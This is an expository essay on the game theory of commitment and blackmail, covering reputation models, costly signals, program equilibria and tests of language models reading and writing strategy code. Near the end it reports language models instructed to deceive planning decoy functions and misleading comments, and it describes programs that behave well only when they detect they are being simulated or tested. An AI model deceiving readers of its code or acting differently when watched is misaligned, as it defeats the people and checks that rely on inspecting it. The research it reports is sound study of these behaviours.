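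Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory could do best in every problem, since a mind reader might reward people just for following a rival theory, or for what they would do in some other problem. They claim only that their theory seems to do best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet made this notion precise. By that standard No-mega is unfair, because he pays people for what they would do in a different game. But Omega's $10,000 also depends on what you would do in a situation you aren't in. The mugging is fair if heads and tails are two branches of one dilemma, but not if they are separate dilemmas. An updateless agent treats them as one dilemma, but someone who has already seen the coin land may treat them as two.

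This also limits what the argument about imitation proves. If payoffs depend only on an agent's policy, the best policy by its earlier beliefs is at least as good, by those beliefs, as any other. It doesn't follow that the policy is best by the agent's current beliefs, or that it would do best in a world where agents were punished for reasoning about policies at all.

### Keeping faith with a past self

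The 2026 LessWrong post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* suggests keeping the recommendations of functional decision theory but dropping the claim that they are rational choices. It invites the reader to make a "great commitment" now to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study how we should force our future selves to be irrational, out of something like loyalty to, or cooperation with, the selves who made the commitment.

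The post tests the idea on a harsher version of a case that MacAskill had used against functional decision theory. You must open one of two transparent boxes. The right one will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death. Omega put the bomb there only if it predicted that you would choose the right box on seeing a bomb in the left, and its predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. Beforehand, you would do best to commit to the left box, because even if burning to death is a trillion times worse than the cleaning, the risk of it is only a trillionth as bad as certain cleaning. Functional decision theorists say you should still open the left box when you can see the bomb, and Schwarz calls this insane. The post instead describes a person who knows that opening the left box is terrible for her and does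 it because she won't betray her past self.

The post concedes that whether anyone could keep such a commitment when her life was at stake is an empirical question. In a comment on topynate's earlier post, brianm thought he could make himself pay Omega because he would feel bad about breaking his word to himself, but he doubted that this would work if Omega asked him to murder fifteen people. topynate wondered what would hold him to the policy even for $100 once he was sure that he would never face another such problem. He would have to value keeping to it for its own sake at more than $100.

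The proposal is close to Parfit's position, but with a resolution instead of the drug. It recommends making the great commitment, so it gives someone who meets Omega without having made it no reason to pay. Calling the commitment tautologically good, as the post does, is too hasty, because No-mega would reward people who hadn't made it.

A commenter who appears to be Wei Dai objected that the proposal stops contesting what "rational" means, which he considered more important than making the recommendations easier to accept. He didn't want to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational before anyone had ruled out a more elegant view, that we should simply do what is rational at all times. The post's author agreed that the new description ultimately fails, but defended it as a way to start conversations with people who find functional decision theory absurd. He also suggested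 that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with decisions and the other with commitments. The commenter was wary of a compromise that would win converts quickly but leave people more confused about the concept later.

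## Why past conduct does not show what an agent would do elsewhere

Even if there is a fact about what the baron would do after a refusal, the countess can only see how he responds to what she actually does. She would have to refuse him to find out, and blackmail works by giving her a reason never to refuse.

### What a payment teaches the countess

Suppose she is sure that the baron is one of two kinds. A committed baron follows the blackmail tactic and will expose her if she refuses to pay. A harmless baron stays silent whatever she does. Let *q* be her probability that he is committed. As with the stubborn barons, she does better to pay if *q* is above 0.1.

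Say that *q* is 0.2. She pays, and he keeps quiet. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new probability that he is committed:

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2.

The two 1s are the probabilities that a committed baron and a harmless one would keep quiet after a payment. Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, is also 1, so his silence is not evidence for either possibility. If she pays every month for ten years and he keeps quiet all 120 times, she learns that he isn't the sort who talks even when paid, but she was never worried about that, and she still puts the probability at 0.2.

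A refusal would show at once whether the baron is committed, because only a committed baron would reveal the affair. The countess's decision to risk this test should depend on how many demands she expects. Suppose the affair can come out only once and she expects *N* demands. If she meets them all, she pays 10*N*. If she refuses the first, she loses 100*q* on average and nothing after that, because either the baron has proved harmless or the secret is out. With *q* at 0.2, she should refuse if she expects more than two demands. But if each demand went to a different countess, each would pay, because anyone who refused would bear the whole risk while the others got most of the benefit.

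She is also more likely to go on overestimating a harmless baron than underestimating a committed one. She discovers that a baron was committed when she refuses him and he carries out his threat. But if she pays a harmless baron, she never sees what he would have done had she refused, so nothing corrects her mistake.

In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) named situations like the second. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given his or her beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about the moves actually made but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. A harmless baron and a countess who is certain that he would expose her fit this definition. They are not in a Nash equilibrium, because she would actually do better to refuse him.

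The definition lets the countess believe anything about a refusal, even if she knows what the baron wants. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that it therefore leaves out the predictions people make by thinking about each other's interests. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine proposed a stricter version in which players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs. If the countess knows that the baron would lose 100 by talking, and that he is free to choose, she can conclude that he would keep quiet, which she couldn't learn from his record. But this works only if he is free to choose, and she is trying to find out whether he has bound himself.

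### Reputation and imitation

She might also look at how he has treated other people. Economists usually study this with the "chain-store paradox", which Selten published in 1978. An incumbent firm faces a different challenger in each of a series of markets. By backward induction it never fights, even though one might expect it to fight the first few challengers to frighten off the rest. It has nothing to gain from fighting in the last market, so the last challenger enters whatever has happened before. Fighting in the second-to-last market therefore deters nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market.

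In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt about the incumbent changes this. If challengers think the incumbent might be a "tough" firm that always fights, an ordinary ("weak") incumbent has a reason to behave like a tough one.

Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, set out the payoffs in a form that makes the effect easy to calculate. With numbers filled in, they might be as follows:

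| What happens in a market | Challenger | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger stays out | 0 | 2 |
| It enters and the incumbent accommodates it | 0.5 | 0 |
| It enters and the incumbent fights | −0.5 | −1 |

A challenger stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is above 0.5. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that the incumbent is tough. In a single market that isn't enough, and the challenger enters. If there are two markets, a weak incumbent may fight in the first to protect the second. In equilibrium it does so with probability 3/7, which makes the total chance of a fight

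0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and the first challenger stays out. If it entered by mistake and met a fight, the second challenger would put the chance of toughness at 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which leaves it indifferent between entering and staying out. With two markets to go, a 25% chance of toughness is enough to deter entry, and every further market halves the figure. With ten to go, about one chance in a thousand is enough.

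The firm's reputation rests on a suspicion challengers had from the start, that it might be tough. This suspicion keeps them out of the early markets, so nobody sees the firm fight there. If someone does enter and the firm fights, that is only weak evidence of toughness, because a weak firm would often have fought too. In the last market a weak firm no longer fights to look tough, so even a challenger who knows everything the firm did earlier can't know whether it would fight now.

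An ordinary baron could imitate a committed one in the same way, but it would cost him much more. Exposing one countess costs him 100, so he needs ten later payments to break even. If his victims know he has only two or three affairs left to exploit, they can work out that he has no reason to keep pretending.

### How much opponents have to see

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proved a much more general result. A long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once and know everything that happened before. If the opponents give any positive probability to his being bound to the strategy he would most like to commit to, and he is patient enough, his average payoff is nearly as high as a public commitment would earn him. This is true in every Nash equilibrium, whatever else the opponents suspect about him.

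The proof works by counting surprises, as Schmidt (1992) explains in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*. Suppose the opponents initially give probability *μ* to the player's being committed. If they think the committed act has a chance below *π* and then see it, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that he is committed by more than 1/*π*. A probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most

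log *μ* / log *π*

times.

For a baron with a long line of victims, the limit is surprisingly low. A victim refuses only if she thinks the chance of exposure is below 0.1, so each refusal that he punishes makes the next victim at least ten times as confident that he is committed. If the first victim thinks there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that he is committed, three exposures raise this to at least 1 in 2, and every later victim pays. The three exposures cost him 300, which he recovers from the next thirty payments. Later victims will pay even if they aren't certain that he is committed, as long as they think an ordinary baron would also expose them to protect his reputation.

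Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs modifying when the players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same to an opponent. This is less of a problem for threats than for promises. A victim who doesn't believe the baron's threat refuses, which gives him the chance to prove her wrong. But a lender who expects a borrower to default doesn't lend, so a borrower who would have repaid never gets to show it. Similarly, if the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker can judge only from experience, she leaves behind everyone she distrusts and never learns which of them would have paid.

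The result also assumes that each opponent plays only once. A countess who deals with the same baron for years may refuse him even when she expects him to punish her, because she cares about what he will do later. Schmidt shows that a player who is sufficiently more patient than his opponent still gets at least his commitment payoff if the game is one of "conflicting interests", where his favourite commitment holds his opponent to the worst result he could force on her if she responded as well as she could. Fighting holds a challenger to 0, which a challenger can always get by staying out. Blackmail leaves the countess at −10, but a baron who revealed the affair regardless would hold her to −100, so their game is not one of conflicting interests. Schmidt's theorem would therefore not guarantee the baron his money even if they could repeat the game indefinitely.

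Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, trace the difficulty to moves off the expected path of play. In an example of Schmidt's, the opponent must consider a "perverse" type, who behaves just like the committed type as long as play goes as expected but reacts differently if she departs from it. She can't tell the two types apart without departing, which she is afraid to do.

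Their remedy is to add noise to the patient player's view of his opponent's choices, so that he sometimes thinks she has defied him when she hasn't. Every punishment and reward in his strategy is then used occasionally, and she learns how he would respond to everything. They illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. Each intended move goes wrong with a small probability *ε*. If player 2 is patient and player 1 is much more patient, player 1 gets close to 3/2 − 2*ε* in every Nash equilibrium, which is nearly the most he could get without driving player 2 to give up on cooperation. As errors become rarer, player 1 has to be more patient, because player 2 takes longer to learn.

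A committed baron would benefit in the same way from unreliable mail. Occasionally he would expose a countess whose payment got lost, and all the others would see that he meant his threat.

### When the commitment itself is hard to see

Noise of this kind obscures what the victim has done, but noise that obscures what the threatener has committed himself to can have the opposite effect. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even a slight chance of misreading a first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. In the paper's example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

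| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they choose at the same time, the leader plays C, which gives him 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is always to match him, so the follower also plays C, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees his move, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

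Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is right 99% of the time. If she is certain that he plays S, she treats a report of C as an error and plays S regardless. But then he should switch to C and take 6, so there is no equilibrium in which he plays S for certain. If she is certain that he plays C, she ignores a report of S for the same reason, and he gains nothing by switching. Both playing C is therefore the only equilibrium in pure strategies, those in which nobody chooses at random, and the 1% error rate removes the leader's whole advantage.

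The trouble is that a follower who is certain of the leader's choice has no use for evidence about it. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out strategies that involve chance. If the leader sometimes plays C, a report of C is worth taking seriously. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for the random equilibria of a similar game, and these also fit Bagwell's payoffs. With 1% noise, the three equilibria are:

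| | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after a report of S | Follower plays S after a report of C | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | never | never | never | 4 |
| Low commitment | 1% | 51% | never | 4.01 |
| High commitment | 99% | always | 49% | 4.99 |

In the last of these equilibria, when the follower sees a report of C, the leader is exactly as likely to have played C as to have been misread. She is therefore indifferent between her replies, and she mixes them so as to punish the leader just enough to make him indifferent between his moves too. He keeps nearly all the value of committing, provided he breaks his commitment one time in a hundred. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that this kind of equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time.

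Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection selects the one with high commitment. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, applied many different models of learning and evolution to Bagwell's game and found that almost all allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

Huck and Müller tested this with students at Humboldt University in Berlin, who played for money and never met the same partner twice. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, 7 of 20 chose it at first and 14 by the end, and in a longer session 9 of 11 leaders chose S in each of the last three rounds. Followers who saw a report of S answered with C, as Bagwell's equilibrium requires, in only 16 of 212 cases. They seem to have taken the report as true,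 and the leaders learned to rely on this. The leaders' choices also fit the high-commitment equilibrium, but reports of C were too rare to show whether followers were mixing their replies. *The Fragility of Commitment* similarly shows that a small cost of looking at the leader's move destroys the value of commitment among fully rational players, but that the value returns if they are only approximately rational.

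The baron's position differs from the leader's because he loses nothing by keeping a threat that succeeds. If the countess is certain that he has bound himself, she pays whatever the evidence, so he gains nothing by secretly remaining free. Payment with blackmail is therefore still an equilibrium when she might misread his contract. Refusal with not-a-word is also an equilibrium, because a countess who is certain that he never signs such contracts will take an apparent one for a mistake. He could choose between these outcomes by signing when she saw the contract perfectly, but with noise the outcome depends on what she already believes. If a lawyer charges him even a small fee, payment with blackmail is no longer an equilibrium, since he would rather save the fee and let her go on believing that he has signed.

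### Contracts that nobody sees

Michael Katz's 1991 paper *Game-Playing Agents: Unobservable Contracts as Precommitments* is about the limiting case, a contract that the other side can't see at all. Such a contract looks useless, like the baron's secret commitment. If the seller can't see the bet that Schelling's house buyer places, the bet has no effect on the asking price, and it may stop the buyer from making a purchase that would have left him better off. So the buyer has no reason to place the bet, and a seller who realizes this won't expect him to have done so.

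Adolph and Wolfstetter apply similar reasoning to the chain store. Kreps and Wilson had assumed that some incumbents are tough. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a firm might be tough because it had precommitted, for instance through its managers' contracts, but didn't ask whether a rational firm would choose to. Adolph and Wolfstetter therefore suppose that the incumbent has, with a small probability, a device that binds it to any plan it likes, and that challengers can't see which plan it chose.

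If an incumbent has committed to fighting entrants in some of its markets, a weak firm will copy it until the last of those markets. The challenger there has therefore learned nothing from past conduct, still thinks commitment unlikely, and enters. The committed firm then has to fight at a loss, and the fight deters nobody because everybody knows the firm will never fight again. It would have done better with a different plan. This reasoning rules out every plan that includes a fight, so challengers enter every market and the incumbent never resists. The same happens if challengers see the plan with a slight chance of error, because a weak firm can announce the same plan at no cost. Adolph and Wolfstetter considered only plans without randomness, and they acknowledge that random plans might make commitment effective here, as they do in Bagwell's game.

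Their result bears on the 2010 dispute. A few barons who were stubborn from birth give every ordinary baron somebody to imitate. But if barons have to choose stubbornness in private, they may have no reason to, and then there is nobody to imitate. So the two kinds of commitment that the critic wanted to treat as one can have very different effects on what a countess should believe, even before she has met anyone.

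### Costly signals and small doses of harm

A harmless baron can announce a commitment as easily as a committed one, so economists look for signals that only a committed baron would find worth sending. Suppose the woman he is threatening thinks there is a 5% chance that he is committed, so she intends to refuse to pay. Before she decides, he can burn some money in front of her. Being believed is worth 110 to him if he is committed, because he gets 10 instead of losing 100, but only 10 if he is harmless. Burning 20 therefore proves that he is committed, since a harmless baron would lose more than he gained, and she pays.

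But this leaves the committed baron with −10, while the harmless one, whom she refuses, ends up with 0. Burning less than 10 wouldn't help, since harmless barons would do the same. The signal can help a baron who is stuck with his commitment, but it gives an uncommitted baron no reason to commit. To profit from blackmail, he needs evidence that costs less than the blackmail earns.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, suggest dividing the threat into pieces as another solution. Their blackmailer has no power to commit and would suffer from carrying out the threat. He extracts nothing if he can only carry out the whole threat or none of it, however long the relationship lasts, but he may be able to extract nearly everything the victim has to lose if he can take a visible step that only risks disaster.

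Suppose that the countess pays the baron 2 a month, and that both of them discount the future at 5% a month, so that all the later payments together are worth 40 today. One month she doesn't pay. If he does nothing, she concludes that he never will, and stops paying for good. Exposing her would cost him 100, so he won't do that. But he could drop a hint that has a probability *p* of bringing the affair to light. If the secret survives, she goes back to paying. The hint is worthwhile for him if

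40(1 − *p*) ≥ 100*p*,

which holds for any *p* up to about 29%. Skipping a payment saves her 2 but gives her a probability *p* of losing 100 instead of the 40 she would otherwise go on to pay. She therefore does better to pay whenever *p* is above 1/30. A hint with a 10% risk satisfies both conditions. It would be in his interest to carry out this smaller threat if the occasion arose, so it passes the test of subgame perfection without any contract, oath or rewritten program.

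Schwarz and Sonin's historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. When France recalled d'Eon after a feud with the ambassador, d'Eon demanded money and permission to stay, and threatened to reveal the letters. The French court found the demand ridiculous, because publishing them would have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both France and England. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the correspondence and vague hints that there was more. Each hint might have prompted the English to steal the rest. The court let d'Eon stay and granted an allowance.

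In this model, the blackmailer makes a partial leak because the future payments are worth the risk. The leak looks like a way of demonstrating commitment, but he isn't committed to anything. The victim's expectations still matter a great deal, since the same model has another equilibrium in which she never pays and he never acts. If she will refuse him anyway, a partial leak only endangers him.

The argument also requires that there be no fixed limit on how many times the blackmailer can hurt the victim. Schwarz and Sonin note that with such a limit, the victim pays nothing in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Suppose the blackmailer has twenty letters to leak. Once only one is left, leaking it would make him worse off and protect no later payment, so he wouldn't leak it, and the victim won't pay to keep it secret. He therefore has no later payment to protect by leaking the nineteenth either,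 and the same reasoning applies to each earlier letter, as it did to the incumbent's threat to fight.

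## Showing the decision procedure itself

Once the countess pays, the baron stays silent whether or not he is committed, so she can't learn which from his silence. If he is a program, she can find out by running a copy of it before she decides. Suppose she again thinks there is a 20% chance that he is committed. Without the copy, she pays and loses 10. With it, she pays only if he is committed, and loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, so running the copy is worth 8 to her.

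The baron may gain too. If she had thought there was only a 5% chance that he was committed, she would have refused him, and a committed baron would have had to ruin them both. By showing her his program, he gets his 10.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz gave the standard account of games between readable programs in 2004. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program that reads the text of the other players' programs and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

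The usual example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs for you:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so without programs both defect and get 1 each. Suppose instead that both submit a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so each player gets 3. If one player submitted anything else, the other's CliqueBot would defect and the first player would get at most 1, so both submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium. Either player would gain 2 by defecting after the texts matched, but CliqueBot has no later step at which to defect.

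Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this kind of cooperation is very fragile. If somebody in another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions defect against each other, even though both programmers wanted the same thing.

Tennenholtz used programs of this type to prove a folk theorem. Players can get any achievable set of payoffs in a program equilibrium, provided that each gets at least as much as he or she could secure if the others did their worst. In the baron's game, the countess can always stop him from getting more than 0, and he can hold her to −100. Successful blackmail, which gives him 10 and her −10, meets the condition, and so does a refusal followed by silence, which gives them both 0. Readable programs can therefore make either his threat or her refusal believable, and the theorem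 doesn't determine which of them prevails.

### Cooperation by proof

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described a more tolerant program, FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. The opponent's code can be quite different from FairBot's.

It is not obvious what two FairBots would do. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so one might expect both to search in vain and then defect. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain. The argument runs as follows:

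1. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If a proof of *P* existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true.
3. The proof system that the programs use can establish step 2 for itself, from their source code.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*.
5. So a proof of *P* exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

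A real program can't search for ever, so DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation") searches only for proofs up to some length *k*. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* showed that two DupocBots still cooperate if *k* is large enough. If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit a DupocBot, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate.

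### Cooperation by simulation

A third kind of program runs its opponent instead of proving things about it. The simplest version does whatever the opponent does against it, but two such programs would never finish, because each run of one would start a run of the other. Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium" (2019) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, it runs the opponent to see what the opponent does against this program, and copies the result.

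When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability *e* of being the last. If *e* is 0.1, there are nine simulations on average, and the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players get 3.

A program that always defects gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 the rest of the time:

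5*e* + 1 × (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*.

This is less than 3 if *e* is below 0.5. A rival that defects only some of the time is harder to deter. Suppose it cooperates with probability *p*, drawing fresh random numbers on every run. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability *c* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, and the rival gets

3*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*c*)

on average. With *e* at 0.4, a rival that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02, which is slightly more than it would get by cooperating every time. This kind of rival stops being profitable only when *e* is 1/3 or less.

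The three constructions compare as follows:

| Program | When it cooperates | Cooperates with a reworded copy | What a constant defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | the texts match | no | 1 |
| FairBot or DupocBot | it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates | yes, if the proof is short enough | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program | with probability *e*, or if the opponent cooperates when run | yes | 1 + 4*e* |

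*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that Oesterheld's simulating program and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other, and that this pair too is an equilibrium. The programmers need to agree on an outcome, but not on how their programs check for it.

Simulation becomes difficult with three players. Each program has two others to run, so every simulation starts 2(1 − *e*) new ones on average. If *e* is 0.1, that is 1.8 new simulations each time, and ten levels down there are about 357 on average. Cooper and colleagues prevent this growth by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They describe this as a decentralised version of a joint simulation device that Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer had proposed. Their programs can then reach any achievable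 outcome that gives every player strictly more than that player could secure alone. Cooper and colleagues also prove that programs relying on simulation without shared random numbers can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

Simulation also fails if the simulated program can detect it. A rival could cooperate in every simulation, defect in the real game, and get 5. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, therefore hide from each program how many levels of simulation it is inside. The countess needs a similar precaution, because a harmless baron could write a program that exposes her only in runs that look like tests, and collect 10 for a threat he was never going to carry out.

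### Programs that resist analysis

No general method can work out what every program will do. Suppose the countess had an analyser that correctly predicted any program she gave it. The baron could write a program that contains a copy of the analyser, uses it to predict its own response to a refusal, and then does the opposite. The analyser would either be wrong about this program or never reach an answer. Rice's theorem extends this result to almost any question about how programs behave.

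That rules out a method that works for all programs, but the countess may need one only for the programs she meets. Theorists usually restrict the game to programs that are certain to halt when they play each other. The countess could also announce that she will treat any program she can't analyse as harmless. A baron who wanted to threaten her would then have to write a program she could analyse. DupocBot has a similar policy, since it defects whenever it fails to find a proof, whatever the reason.

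Even short programs can be hard to predict. DupocBot has a counterpart called CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Each takes only a few lines to write, but how they play against each other was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* solved it. That paper also translated its framework into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

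Analysing an opponent's program has proved even harder in real contests. In a 2013 tournament, entrants submitted arbitrary programs that received each other's source code. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that attempts to analyse opponents went so badly that the top three programs ignored the code they received and played at random.

### What else the code gives away

A player who shows a program may reveal more than a strategy. The baron's program might contain his evidence of the affair, or the lowest payment he would accept. If the countess read that he would accept 2, she would not pay him 10.

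Economists have found that one disclosure often leads to others. If the barons with the most threatening programs show them, the remaining barons look less dangerous as a group, and the most dangerous of them then have a reason to show theirs. Under a range of conditions, this continues until everyone acts as though all the information were public. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which this fails because the same inspection reveals both a strength and a weakness.

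Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each side 0.1. The second country would win 80% of the time if its army is strong and 20% if it is weak, so war is worth 0.7 to a strong country and 0.1 to a weak one. The first country can't tell which it faces, thinks the two equally likely, and makes a single offer. Either type would accept 0.7, which would leave the first country with 0.3 for certain. If it offers 0.1, a weak opponent accepts and leaves it with 0.9, while a strong one fights and leaves it with 0.1 on average, so its expected payoff is 0.5. It therefore makes the low offer, and there is a war whenever the second country is strong.

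A strong country could prevent this war by letting inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also find a weak point, which the other country could then attack. So the strong country keeps them out and fights, although both sides would prefer a split of 0.75 and 0.25.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose information conditionally. The second country's program opens the army to inspection only if the first country's program would respond by accepting the agreed split and not exploiting the weak point. Otherwise, it discloses nothing and fights. They prove that such programs let players reach any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure against punishment by the others.

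They also show how to build the devices by extending Oesterheld's simulating program. Because the programs sometimes cooperate without checking, a player can still gain a little by cheating. The gain is at most (1 − *e*)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it if *e* is 0.01.

The other side might still read the secrets straight from the code, without waiting for the program to disclose them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules and showing only the strategy. Software agents could also place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would read each other completely and report only what their programs had agreed to do and disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would erase its contents.

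### Whether the program shown is the one that runs

A harmless baron can write the blackmail program in a few minutes, hand it to the countess and run something else, so the program's text is no better evidence than his word. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention the difficulty of proving that shared code governs one's behaviour as an obstacle to their scheme. For a threat it is the main obstacle, because the blackmail program is easy to write but following it after a refusal would hurt the baron.

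A program game excludes this kind of fraud because it runs whatever programs the players submit. Submitting a program therefore binds the player, and letting others read it is a separate step that reveals the commitment. Tennenholtz's theorem assumes that players can make commitments and describes what they can achieve by reading each other's.

This helps with the 2010 argument over whether the countess should care about the baron's original program or the edited one. FAWS's defender chose the edited one, but his answer assumes that nobody edits the program again before it responds to her. A baron who has rewritten it once can do so again after she refuses.

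If the countess runs her copy to completion, she will see any changes that the program makes to itself after a refusal, but not what the baron will do at his keyboard. Once she has refused, switching the program off saves him 100, just as keeping quiet did when there was no program. To know whether he would switch it off, she has to know about the baron himself, because he controls the program. The critic was right to want her to look beyond the edited code, but she needs to look for the power to edit it again. The original code matters only as evidence of how the baron would use that power.

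So the baron has to give up his access. Suppose he locks his letters in a machine that will post them on Friday unless it receives the money, and he lets her engineer take the machine apart beforehand. She no longer has to trust the baron's nerve, but she does have to trust the machine, including the engineer's judgement that it has no hidden switch. She also has to trust that the letters inside are genuine, that no accomplice has a key, and that the baron hasn't bribed the postman to bring them back. More testing can make her surer of the machine, but not of these other conditions.

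Mathematical proof doesn't remove either kind of trust. In 2026 Tristan Stérin used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for bugs in proof assistants, the programs that mathematicians use to check proofs. He found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of a false statement, but found no such error in Lean's official checker. Rocq's developers fixed the bugs. But even a flawless checker can confirm only that a program meets its written specification, not that the specification covers everything the countess cares about or that the baron's computer is running that program.

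The history of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a public program on the Ethereum blockchain, illustrates both problems. In 2016 attackers used a bug in its code to drain about $50 million. Anyone could have read the code beforehand, but that did not prevent the attack. Investors had also relied on nobody being able to override the program, but enough of Ethereum's community acted together to do so, adopting a changed version of the blockchain that returned the money.

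### Language models as readers of code

Large language models can read programs that defeated the entrants in 2013. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models do this, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave each program's code to a model and asked whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It scored 88.0% when they removed the comments and the revealing strategy names, and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that use random numbers.

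The question in this test is too easy to show whether a model can verify a threat. A program that always cooperates, one that answers each defection with a single defection, and one that never forgives a defection all behave identically against a constant cooperator. A model could therefore get full marks without working out how any of them would respond to a defection, which is what a prospective defector needs to know.

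In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of ten runs had ten stages, and at each stage both models wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played. Some models had instructions simply to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive when it helped. Programs read their opponents' code much less after the first stage, but the models kept adapting. A judge model classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as developed independently of what the opponent had just done.

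Only the models instructed to deceive often wrote programs meant to mislead. One of them, playing a game about collecting coins on a grid, planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move. It planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The finished program left out the decoy and the comments, and a careful reader could have seen what it did. Still, a reader who judged programs by their labels would be easy to fool, and a blackmailer has more to gain from such deception than a player in a coin game.

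Deception had no clear advantage. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate evolution in a mixed population, the plain score-maximizers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative models and populations of deceptive ones were both stable.

They also asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs, a looser version of CliqueBot. The model wrote the two programs in each pair separately, with no way to coordinate. Over ten games of twenty rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round in which both had cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases. Programs evidently don't need identical text to cooperate, although here the same model wrote both programs from the same instructions.

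Glass has each player write a strategy in ordinary prose instead of code. A language model reads two players' strategies and decides whether one player, the dictator, would share a sum of money equally with the other or take it all. In his first tournament, each of nine strategies played dictator to all nine, including itself. "Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it, came first. "Selfish", which always takes everything, came last because only the unconditionally generous strategy shared with it. Seven of the nine strategies were conditional in some way, which helped those that reward reciprocity.

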